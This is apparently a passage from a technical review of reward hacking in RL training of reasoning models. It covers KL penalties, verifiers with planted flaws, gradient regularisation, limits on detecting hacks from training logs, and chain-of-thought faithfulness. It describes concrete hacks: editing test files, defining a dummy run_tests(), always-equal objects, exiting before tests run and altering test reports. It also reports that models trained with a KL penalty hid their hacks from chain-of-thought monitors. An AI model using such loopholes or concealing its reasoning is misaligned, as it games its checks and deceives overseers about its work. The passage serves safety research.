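Gao and colleagues could plot gold reward against KL because they had built both the gold reward and the proxy. Researchers can do something similar for reasoning models by training against a reward with a known flaw and scoring the same responses with a correct check that plays no part in training. Several studies from 2026 do this, and they give fairly good evidence that a KL penalty can delay hacking and can sometimes prevent it for a whole training run. But none of them plots true reward against KL on a reasoning task, so they provide very little evidence on whether hacking begins at a repeatable distance from the reference policy, as it must for a KL budget to work.

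### Rewards with a known flaw

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest environments. The policy has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, 3 × 5 + 7 works. One Python file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second file tests the result. The policy can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. The policy can therefore hack the proxy reward by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by making the test always return True.

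In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a flawed grader. Each problem statement names a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the solution. During training, the grader also accepts the policy's own version of that function, as long as it runs without an error, so an empty function earns the same 3 points as a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a hack if it defined such a function and its solution was wrong, and they measured accuracy with the real tests.

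*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a post by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, reports training four models on competitive programming problems whose tests have three loopholes. The models were two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. A policy can return an object that counts as equal to everything, exit with a success code before the tests run, or alter the test report. In one set of runs, the system prompt described the loopholes and asked the policy not to use them.

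In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also ran experiments that replaced the mathematical answer check with a judge model, because the answer check leaves little room for hacks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The judge could see the correct answer, but odd formatting could still mislead it. They measured the true reward by answer matching on test problems.

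Li and colleagues chose a task small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. Their model has 101,706 parameters and multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, so there are 64 prompts, each with 100 possible two-digit responses. In the main experiments, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer per prompt. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer.

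In the table, a dash marks details that the main text of *Countdown-Code* leaves out.

| Study | Task | Flaw in the reward | KL coefficients | Use of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Policy can edit the tests | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | LeetCode | Policy can define the test function | None, 0.05 | Penalty |
| Golechha and colleagues | Competitive programming | Three ways to fake a pass | 0, 0.005, 0.02 (also 0.1 for one model) | Penalty, also logged |
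| Ackermann and colleagues | School mathematics | Weak judge model | 0, 0.05 | Penalty |
| Li and colleagues | Multiplication | Accepts chosen wrong answers | Six values, including 0.3 | Penalty, results plotted against the coefficient |

Researchers planted most of these flaws, but a verifier can have similar ones by accident. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains with red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label. RLVR-trained models such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3 took the shortcut of listing the labels one by one, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral did not. This suggests that RLVR encourages the shortcut, although these models differ in many other ways. Comparing finished models can't show when the shortcut appeared during training,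 or at what KL. Developers can look for such flaws before training by feeding the verifier faulty responses and seeing which ones it accepts, as in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026).

### True reward does not always fall

In the experiments with a judge, hacking the judge greatly reduced true reward. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter policy without regularisation, the judge's score rose sharply, while test accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had started to produce unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

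Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar decline in true reward as hacks displaced correct solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the hacks, which made up about 1.2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96 per cent of its responses when it always chose the most likely token.

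In the LeetCode experiment, by contrast, training without a KL penalty raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0 to 45.4 per cent and hacks from zero to 49.8 per cent. Every hack in this study comes with a wrong solution, so hacks and correct solutions don't overlap, and together they make up 95 per cent of responses. Hacks therefore mostly replaced wrong solutions without hacks, not correct ones. Theory predicts this for problems that the policy can't solve, where hacks are the only responses the grader accepts.

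A plot of accuracy against KL for that run might show no peak, even though half the responses were hacks. Gao and colleagues could define a budget by the point where gold reward stops rising, but for a reasoning model the experimenter also has to track the hack rate.

Training against an ordinary answer check can also produce uneven progress. On the MATH dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without regularisation improved at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest group of questions but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the four harder groups. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as hacking a rule-based reward. That seems too strong, because the policy wasn't getting credit for wrong answers and the changes are small. Their GSM8K reward had a clearer weakness, since formatting could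 earn up to 3 points and a correct answer only 2.

### Does a KL penalty delay hacking?

Golechha and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained each of their four models with the KL coefficient β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack at most of these settings. In a wider sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which included a β of 0.1, lower coefficients led to faster hacking. A stronger penalty may also make the chain of thought less faithful. One run learned to hack and then stopped, so some differences between runs may be due to chance. On this evidence, a weak penalty delays hacking but usually doesn't prevent it.

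Zhao and colleagues used a stronger penalty, with β at 0.05, and found no hacks after 200 updates in three runs and under four system prompts. But accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt, so the penalty seems to have prevented most of the useful learning too. The size of this loss is uncertain. Under the training prompt, accuracy was 45.4 per cent without the penalty and 40.7 per cent with it, a gap smaller than the 6.3-point standard deviation of the unpenalised runs. With no system prompt, unpenalised training did not improve accuracy either.

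A KL coefficient of 0.05 still leaves a strong incentive to hack. Suppose the starting model writes the hack once in a million responses to a problem it can't solve. If training makes the model always write the hack, the KL divergence on that problem is 13.8 nats and the penalty is 0.69. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so in a group where every response either hacks or fails, a hack's normalised reward is at least 2 points higher than a failure's, which far exceeds the penalty.

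The penalty probably prevented hacks during the run by keeping the policy so close to its starting point that it almost never sampled one, and training can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces. If so, the penalty delayed hacking without removing the incentive for it, and 200 updates were too few to show how long the delay would last. This would also help explain why the smaller penalties failed in the Institute's runs, where the prompt described the loopholes and the policy didn't have to discover them.

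The table gives true accuracy with and without a penalty for the experiments that report both. The penalty coefficient is 0.3 for multiplication and 0.05 for the others.

| Setting | Untrained | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, answer check, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
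| GSM8K, answer check, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| LeetCode, 4 billion parameters | 38.0% | 45.4% | 40.7% |
| Multiplication, each hack accepted on one prompt | 44.1% | 97.8% | 82.1% |

On GSM8K, whether the KL penalty helped depended on the reward. When a judge supplied the reward, the penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing. When an answer check supplied it, the penalty lowered accuracy, by 8 points for the smaller policy. This is consistent with many developers' decision to drop the penalty for mathematics, and suggests that dropping it is riskier for tasks scored by a judge. Improving the reward helped more than adding the penalty, since both policies did much better with the answer check and no penalty than with the judge and a penalty.

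A KL penalty can lead to more hacking than training without one. In Li and colleagues' starting model, hacks made up 12.8 per cent of accepted responses on an average prompt. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one of the 64 prompts, unpenalised training cut this share to about 2.5 per cent, because updates on the other prompts made that answer less likely. With β at 0.3, the share returned to its original level, consistent with the theorem that the ideal penalised policy has the same share of hacks as the starting model.

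Accuracy then fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. A policy that always passed but kept the original share of hacks would be right about 87 per cent of the time, so the restored hacks account for roughly 11 points of the drop. The other 5 points arise because the penalty also stops the policy from always passing.

The opposite can happen when all 64 prompts accept the same wrong answer. In that case, GRPO training raised the share of hacks by 66 percentage points, and a penalty that returned the policy to the original share would have removed that increase. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of accepted responses is better than the mix that training would reach.

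Repairing the data or the verifier avoids this dependence on the starting model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any method they tried. Li and colleagues compared two verifier repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. Accuracy was 98.7 per cent when the repair removed the one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every prompt, and 90.9 per cent when it removed wrong answers that were each accepted on only one prompt. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

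### A penalty under a different prompt

The lost accuracy in the LeetCode experiment may have depended on which responses the penalty applied to. Zhao and colleagues proposed persona-preserving regularisation, which gives rewards under one system prompt and penalises KL under another. In their runs, they rewarded the policy under an "expert Python programmer" prompt and penalised its KL divergence from the starting model only on responses it wrote without a system prompt.

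With the same coefficient of 0.05, this reduced hacking to at most 0.2 per cent under all four test prompts. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2 per cent, close to the 45.4 per cent reached without a penalty. Even at a coefficient of 0.01, hacking was at most 0.7 per cent, except under a prompt that described the loophole and invited the policy to use it.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. On their account, a newly discovered hack spreads from the training prompt to the default persona, where the penalty discourages it. They suggest that training then has fewer chances to sample and reinforce the hack.

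The result means that the KL counted against a budget depends on the prompts used to measure it. A policy could move far from the reference policy under the training prompt but very little without it. Zhao and colleagues report hacking and accuracy but no KL values, so their results don't show how far each policy moved in either case.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid limiting distance at all. They argue that responses the reward misjudges often sit on narrow peaks. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score when it has one peculiar layout, for example, but not when the layout is slightly different. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training away from such peaks. Write J for the expected proxy reward and ∇J for its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The method maximises

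J − γ·‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second term is the squared size, or norm, of the gradient, and it needs no reference policy.

Differentiating that term exactly would be expensive, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary gradient of the loss, g₁, shifts the parameters by ε times g₁, and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses. In their code, the update then uses

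g₁ + (γ/ε)·(g₂ − g₁)

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancelled out and the update used g₂ alone. Computing the extra gradient lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a link between sharp peaks and errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the true rewards of any two similar responses differ by at most a. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than a. The proxy's loss on preference comparisons then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

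2·[σ(K) − σ(a)]²·P

where σ is the logistic function. With a at 0.1, K at 2 and P at 10 per cent, the excess is at least 0.025. The assumption about true reward fits mathematics badly, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, because one changed digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Gradient regularisation nevertheless worked well on GSM8K. With the judge, it raised accuracy to 41.0 per cent for the smaller policy and 67.8 per cent for the larger one, compared with 24.2 and 55.5 per cent under the KL penalty. With the answer check, it reached 56.2 and 75.7 per cent, also better than training without regularisation. The comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation, because Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for it but took both γ and the KL coefficient from their preference experiments without tuning them for mathematics.

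The gradient norm may also work as a warning signal. In the unregularised run with the smaller policy and the judge, it rose as hacking began and true accuracy collapsed. Unlike a KL reading, it doesn't require keeping the original model. But a high norm isn't specific to hacking, since in summarisation runs with reference resets it also spiked just after each reset, when the reward was rising quickly.

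A low norm doesn't prove safety either. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a policy could settle in a flat region where the proxy reward is consistently wrong. Their judge over-rewarded particular kinds of formatting, which is consistent with a narrow peak. An empty run_tests() function may be more like a flat region, because the LeetCode grader accepts it regardless of the accompanying solution. Good results against formatting exploits may therefore not carry over to loopholes in code.

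### What resets do to the reward

DeepSeek-R1 combined a small KL penalty with periodic replacement of the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues worked out that, for the ideal policy, k stretches between replacements with penalty coefficient β have the same effect as one stretch with coefficient β/k. This is because each stretch multiplies a response's probability by the usual factor of exp(R/β), where R is the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 stretches at 0.001 would amount to one stretch at about 0.00004.

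At that ideal optimum, resets can't change the share of hacks among a prompt's accepted responses, because the share is the same for every β. In practice, resets changed the outcome of preference training. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model. They compared training with a β of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps to training with a β of 0.06 and no resets. According to the calculation, the two are equivalent after five stretches. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

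They also plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model, the only such plot in these studies. Resets achieved a better gold reward than any fixed coefficient they tried. Two policies at the same KL can therefore differ considerably in quality, depending on how they were trained. A budget measured without resets might be wrong for a recipe that uses them, even if a developer keeps the original model and measures KL from it correctly.

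The gains varied between models and tasks. On summarisation, resets raised the win rate of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but made no real difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On general instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for the two smaller models and worse for the largest.

None of these studies tests resets against an exploitable verifier. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each stretch, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next stretch could start with a more reliable reward. The benefit of resets may not carry over to an exploitable verifier, because a loophole in a test file remains open as the policy stabilises.

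### Does hacking begin at a repeatable distance?

None of these studies reports the KL at which hacking began, so they can't answer this question directly. Golechha and colleagues logged KL but present hacking rates by training step. Li and colleagues could calculate KL exactly but plotted their results against β. These studies do show that many other things affect whether and when a policy starts to hack.

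Whether a model learns to hack depends strongly on the starting model. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on data that included o4-mini's few hacks, several of the others began hacking within 100 steps, but Llama-3.1-8B never did. Golechha and colleagues found a similar contrast without any KL penalty. They taught their models about the loopholes through synthetic documents instead of prompts, and both Olmo models then learned to hack, while neither GPT-OSS model did.

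Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data, keeping its size at 2,000 examples. In all three small models they tested, hacking began later with 5 per cent hacks than with 10 or 20 per cent. Models trained on fewer hacks should also need more KL to learn to hack consistently. If each fine-tuned model hacked at the rate in its data, making the hack certain would take 3.0 nats from 5 per cent, 2.3 from 10 per cent and 1.6 from 20 per cent. The reference policy in reinforcement learning is usually the fine-tuned model, so the measured KL would exclude the fine-tuning change that introduced the hack.

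Li and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times, changing only the random seed, with all 64 prompts accepting the same wrong answer. The final hack share ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. Tripling the learning rate increased the average rise in that share from 3 to 60 percentage points. These figures are final shares, not the KL divergence at which hacking began, but they suggest that establishing a threshold takes many seeds.

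Hacking may also start more than once in a run. In some of the Institute's longer runs, a policy learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly.

KL could still be informative within one set-up. With the probabilities in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning target, a policy that always gave the correct answer would be about 1.1 nats from the starting model on average. One that always gave the shared wrong answer would be about 3.3 nats away, because that answer starts out rare on every prompt. A KL far above 1.1 nats would therefore be a reason to look for hacks.

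But this only works because the correct answer usually starts out more common than the hack. On a hard problem, the hack can start out more common. And in a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, small changes in wording could easily hide a difference of 2 nats.

### The missing experiment

To test a KL budget for reasoning models, researchers would need to plot true reward and hack rate against total KL from the original model, across many runs with the same exploitable verifier. *Countdown-Code* and the flawed LeetCode grader would both be suitable, because their true rewards take little compute to measure and don't depend on the loophole. Testing three training recipes at four penalty values, including zero, with five seeds for each combination would take 60 runs.

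This could take little compute at a small scale. One of Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs with a judge took 84 minutes on eight GH200 GPUs, so 60 such runs would take three and a half days on the same machines. Larger policies and longer responses would need more compute. Researchers could save samples from each checkpoint and calculate their KL afterwards, so the original model wouldn't have to run during training. They should use the same prompts throughout, sum the KL over each whole response and record its length, so that they could tell a change in behaviour from a change in length.

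They would also need runs with the loophole closed, like those that Golechha and colleagues used as a baseline for misalignment. These would show how much KL a policy needs to learn without hacking. If policies in these runs typically reach 60 nats and hacking begins at 20 when the loophole is open, a limit that prevents hacking would also prevent most of the learning. If hacking begins at 80, a limit between 60 and 80 would be useful.

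Varying the KL penalty would test whether a stronger penalty only delays hacking or also changes the KL at which it begins. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty slowed the policy's movement but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL. If the same holds for hacking, a stronger penalty will make it begin at a later step but at the same KL. If the KL at which hacking begins changes with the penalty, a budget measured under one coefficient won't apply under another.

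A KL limit also has to work better than a simpler limit on the number of training steps. KL and step count usually rise together, so a KL threshold could appear to predict hacking only because it reflects how long training has lasted. Researchers could test this by choosing a KL limit and a step limit using some of the runs, then applying both to the rest. Repeating the test with different shares of hacks in the fine-tuning data would show whether either limit still works when the starting model changes.

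## What detection loses when the KL term is removed

Testing a KL limit requires KL measurements, and a run without a penalty often produces none. Hugging Face's trainer and Unsloth's training library both tie KL logging to the penalty. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* explains that at the default β of zero, the software never loads a reference model, which saves memory and time. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cites the same saving as a reason to drop the term, along with the familiar argument that checkable answers make the penalty unnecessary, which is not a reason to stop measuring KL.

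Without the reference model, Hugging Face's trainer still logs reward, response length, entropy and the share of tokens that clipping affects, but none of these measures distance from the starting model.

### Logging KL without penalising it

A developer can still measure KL by saving a sample of responses at each checkpoint, along with the policy's log-probability for every token. The reference model then scores the same tokens, which gives the usual sampled estimate of KL without adding anything to the loss. Setting β to one billionth in Hugging Face's trainer should have much the same effect. The software would load the reference model and log KL, but the penalty would be too small to matter. However, the reference model would have to score every response rather than a sample.

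Scoring responses with a reference model adds a modest amount of computation. Generating a response takes one forward pass per token, and training on it takes roughly the equivalent of three more. A reference model of the same size adds one pass to those four, or 25 per cent, if it scores every response, and a little over 1 per cent if it scores one in twenty. The extra time should be smaller still, because a model generates tokens one after another but can score a finished response all at once. Scoring needs about a third of the arithmetic of a policy update, so it would hardly have slowed Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs, where generating responses took over a hundred times as long as an update.

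Memory is the bigger obstacle. A reference model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16-bit precision. The policy, its gradients and the optimiser state typically need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, so the reference model adds about an eighth. That can be too much on a small machine, as it was for *Aryabhata 2*.

Scoring the saved responses on another machine, or after training, avoids the problem. Two hundred responses of 5,000 tokens each total a million tokens, which take about 8 MB to store with their log-probabilities. One H100 GPU running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could score them with a 7-billion-parameter model in about 35 seconds. Some recipes train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. If the run started from that frozen model, switching the adapter off recovers the reference policy without using extra memory.

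A sample of 200 responses measures general drift well but can easily miss rare hacks. Suppose the log-ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 20 nats. The average over 200 responses then has a standard error of 1.4 nats. A hack that becomes the usual response to one prompt in a hundred may add only 0.07 nats to that average, and detecting a change that small would take more than 300,000 responses. Developers should keep the individual values as well as the average, so they can at least read the responses that have become much more likely than under the original model.

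### Why no training log can guarantee detection

Even perfect KL measurements could not guarantee the detection of hacks if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that nothing in a training log can guarantee detection under that condition.

They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones. Suppose two programs pass all the tests for a coding task. Both may be correct, or the second may be a hack that fails on inputs the tests leave out. The verifier accepts both programs in either case, so its results can't show which case is true.

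The proof uses two hypothetical runs of the same training, with one account true in the first run and the other true in the second. Both runs use the same starting model and random numbers, so they begin with the same prompt and sample the same responses. The verifier gives those responses the same rewards. The updates are therefore identical, and both runs begin the second step with the same policy. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two logs are identical, including the prompts, responses, rewards, gradients and parameters. The KL readings also match because KL depends only on the policy and the reference.

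An alarm that uses only the log must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. It either raises a false alarm in the run where every accepted response is correct or misses the hacks in the other run. Randomizing the alarm doesn't help, because its detection rate in one run would still equal its false-alarm rate in the other.

Even if we know that some accepted responses are hacks, the log can't show which ones. Moya and colleagues show this by labelling some accepted responses as correct and others as hacks, then swapping the labels. The log is the same under both labellings, so any verdict on a particular response is wrong under one of them. Training also can't suppress hacks using the log alone, because an update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other.

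This applies to the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference. Moya and colleagues do derive a limit on how far the penalty lets a policy move. In idealised training with exact gradients, the pass rate minus β times KL never falls. A policy that starts at the reference with a pass rate of p therefore satisfies

KL ≤ (1 − p)/β

With p at 0.3 and β at 0.001, the limit is 700 nats, which allows any amount of hacking. If the reference policy hacks once in a thousand responses, β has to exceed about 0.1 before the limit prevents the policy from hacking every time. The penalty also holds back a policy whether it is adopting a hack or abandoning one, as Li and colleagues' multiplication runs showed.

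### High reward and low accuracy

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where the reward was especially misleading. The model had to turn six digits into twelve by following a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. The starting model had learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copies of that wrong answer, and responses the verifier rejects. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, on 320 responses in all, without a KL penalty.

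The table gives averages over five seeds on test prompts. Moya and colleagues report no KL values, so the last column shows the smallest KL divergence consistent with their percentages.

| Policy | Accepted | Correct | Hacks | Least possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | 0 |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.80 |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.97 |

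The two trained policies have almost the same pass rate, but one is nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. The accurate policy must have moved at least 0.97 nats, so a limit of 0.9 nats would have excluded it but might have allowed the inaccurate one. A policy could have reached a pass rate of 99.4 per cent by moving as little as 0.33 nats. Both policies moved further than that because they also changed their mix of accepted responses. An accurate KL measurement could have detected the extra movement, but not whether it was towards correct answers or hacks.

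The difference came from audits, which check whether an accepted response is actually correct. Moya and colleagues used the audited responses to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more common. They removed the part of that change that would also affect the pass rate, and subtracted the rest from the GRPO update. When they audited only some responses, they gave each audited hack more weight to make up for hacks in the unaudited ones. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

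A simpler version, which subtracted the whole estimated change, reached similar final accuracy but took longer. With full auditing, it reached 65.6 per cent accuracy after five rounds, compared with 85.0 per cent for the more careful version.

Auditing was unusually easy in this experiment because a program could compute the right answer and more than half of the accepted responses were hacks from the start. If only 1 per cent of accepted responses are hacks, a developer has to audit 299 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 59 if 5 per cent are hacks. On real coding tasks, each audit may also take expert time, and Moya and colleagues warn that mistaken audits would weaken the correction.

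### What KL could still reveal

Moya and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every account of correctness consistent with the verifier. They point out that a monitor can still succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge about the task can exclude some of those accounts. Developers usually have such knowledge, and someone who knows what the task forbids can often recognise a hack by reading the responses in the training log.

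Past audits could make KL informative in a similar way. Suppose a developer has audited many runs on similar tasks and found that KL passed a certain threshold in 80 per cent of the runs with hacking and 10 per cent of those without it. If one run in five involves hacking, a new run that passes the threshold has a 67 per cent chance of involving it too. This is consistent with the theorem, because the past audits supply information about correctness that the new log lacks. The developer would still need to audit the new run to be sure.

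The theorem also compares accounts of correctness under a single verifier. Closing a loophole changes the verifier, which changes the rewards, the updates and the log. The course of KL over training could therefore differ between runs with and without the loophole.

The same theorem applies to entropy, response length and every other statistic that a program can compute from the policy and its rewards. Dropping the KL reading therefore loses whatever correlation KL has with hacking in typical runs, but it doesn't lose a guarantee, since KL never provided one. None of the experiments with exploitable verifiers measured that correlation.

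### KL as a forecast of forgetting

KL has a better record of predicting the loss of abilities that the training task doesn't use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Across dozens of training settings, GRPO improved performance on the new task with little loss on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning often reached similar performance on the new task, but the model lost much more of its earlier abilities.

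Shenfeld and colleagues tested what predicts forgetting on a network small enough to fully train many times. They first trained it to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve in KL, measured on the digit task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across both training methods.

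The 96 per cent figure that Lambert cites describes a toy image classifier. On the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71 per cent of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

In the toy network, changes in the weights and internal activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The best of these measures explained 58 per cent of the variation. To test whether reducing KL would reduce forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the labels that would solve the digit task with the least KL. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the link between KL and forgetting is more than a coincidence of training method.

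They measured forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas training software normally logs KL(π ‖ π_ref). The usual direction would have served almost as well in the toy network, where it explained 93 per cent of the variation. Forward KL is practical for a developer short of memory, who can sample a fixed set of responses from the original model before training and store their log-probabilities, so that only the current policy has to score them afterwards. However, forward KL remains a poor warning of new hacks.

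Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and measured forward KL for the two smallest models, using 100 examples each time. KL had a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop on other tasks, so a straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation. Some of their results show why a single KL threshold would fail.

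| Model and training task | Training method | KL from starting model | Drop on other tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, general knowledge | Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion, instruction following | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 1 billion, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

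The Llama model trained with GRPO on puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and became slightly better at other tasks. The Qwen model fine-tuned on general knowledge lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. For every model and task in this comparison, GRPO had a smaller KL and a smaller drop than either form of fine-tuning, which accounts for much of the overall correlation. Among the six GRPO runs, the correlation is negative. Six runs are too few to prove much, but they don't support using KL to predict forgetting within reinforcement learning.

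Evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents forgetting is mixed. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero, and found similar gains and losses except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. *APO* (2025) reports a larger effect in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model scored higher on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, for most of training, but its score later fell. The penalised model's score kept rising, and it did consistently better on general benchmarks. The two studies used different models, tasks and training settings, so either result could hold in a new recipe.

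Developers can also measure forgetting by running benchmarks on saved checkpoints. That is more reliable than inferring it from KL, but it covers only the abilities they thought to test. A sharp rise in KL would be a reason to test more widely.

### How a KL penalty can make hacking harder to see

Removing the penalty can also make hacking easier to detect. Developers often look for hacking by reading a policy's chain of thought (CoT) or having another model read it, which works only if the policy writes about what it is doing. In earlier experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom noticed that a run with a KL penalty learned to hack with less faithful reasoning than a run without one. They published a follow-up in June 2026, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*.

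The follow-up used coding problems that the model solved less than 2 per cent of the time, so hacking was almost the only way to earn a reward. Golechha and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) and without one, using three random seeds. The policies trained with the penalty still learned to hack. Another language model judged whether each response's reasoning matched its final code. Reasoning counted as unfaithful if the code contained a hack that the reasoning never mentioned. The reasoning was less faithful with the penalty in all three seeds.

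They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its reasoning was often unfaithful even without a penalty, and adding one raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. They suggest that earlier fine-tuning on correct reasoning for similar problems may explain the high starting rate.

Their explanation is that a KL penalty unintentionally rewards some reasoning over other reasoning. The penalty is equivalent, on average, to a small extra reward for each token that the reference model would have been likely to write. The tests score only the final code, so if the policy can write a hack without first reasoning about it, two responses with the same hack earn the same test reward regardless of their reasoning. The KL term then favours the response whose reasoning is more like the reference model's, and that reasoning would usually be an ordinary attempt to solve the problem.

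Even a small KL coefficient could be enough to discourage a model from describing its hacks. Suppose two responses contain the same code, but one also describes the hack, which adds 20 nats to its log-ratio. At a β of 0.02, that response incurs an extra penalty of 0.4. The reward for passing the tests is much larger, but both responses receive it, so the one without the description scores higher. In the Olmo runs, the KL term made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss. Golechha and colleagues cite earlier work by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a share as low as 1 per cent was enough to restrict a policy's exploration.

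When KL was measured separately on reasoning tokens and code tokens, the reasoning KL was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in a run trained to be faithful. A single KL figure can therefore be misleading, since a policy that hides its hacks may have a lower KL than one that describes them. Logging the two parts separately would be more useful. A high KL on code with a low KL on reasoning might be a warning sign, although nobody has tested it as a detector.

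Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The explanation doesn't account for the unfaithfulness that remained, as a comment under the post also points out. If anything, a penalty on code alone should encourage faithful reasoning, because the original model is presumably more likely to write a hack after reasoning that announces one.

A penalty of 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning faithful in a setup where a successful hack earned a reward of 4. Golechha and colleagues are cautious about this remedy, because a policy trained against a judge may learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier to monitor.

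### How far the faithfulness result may extend

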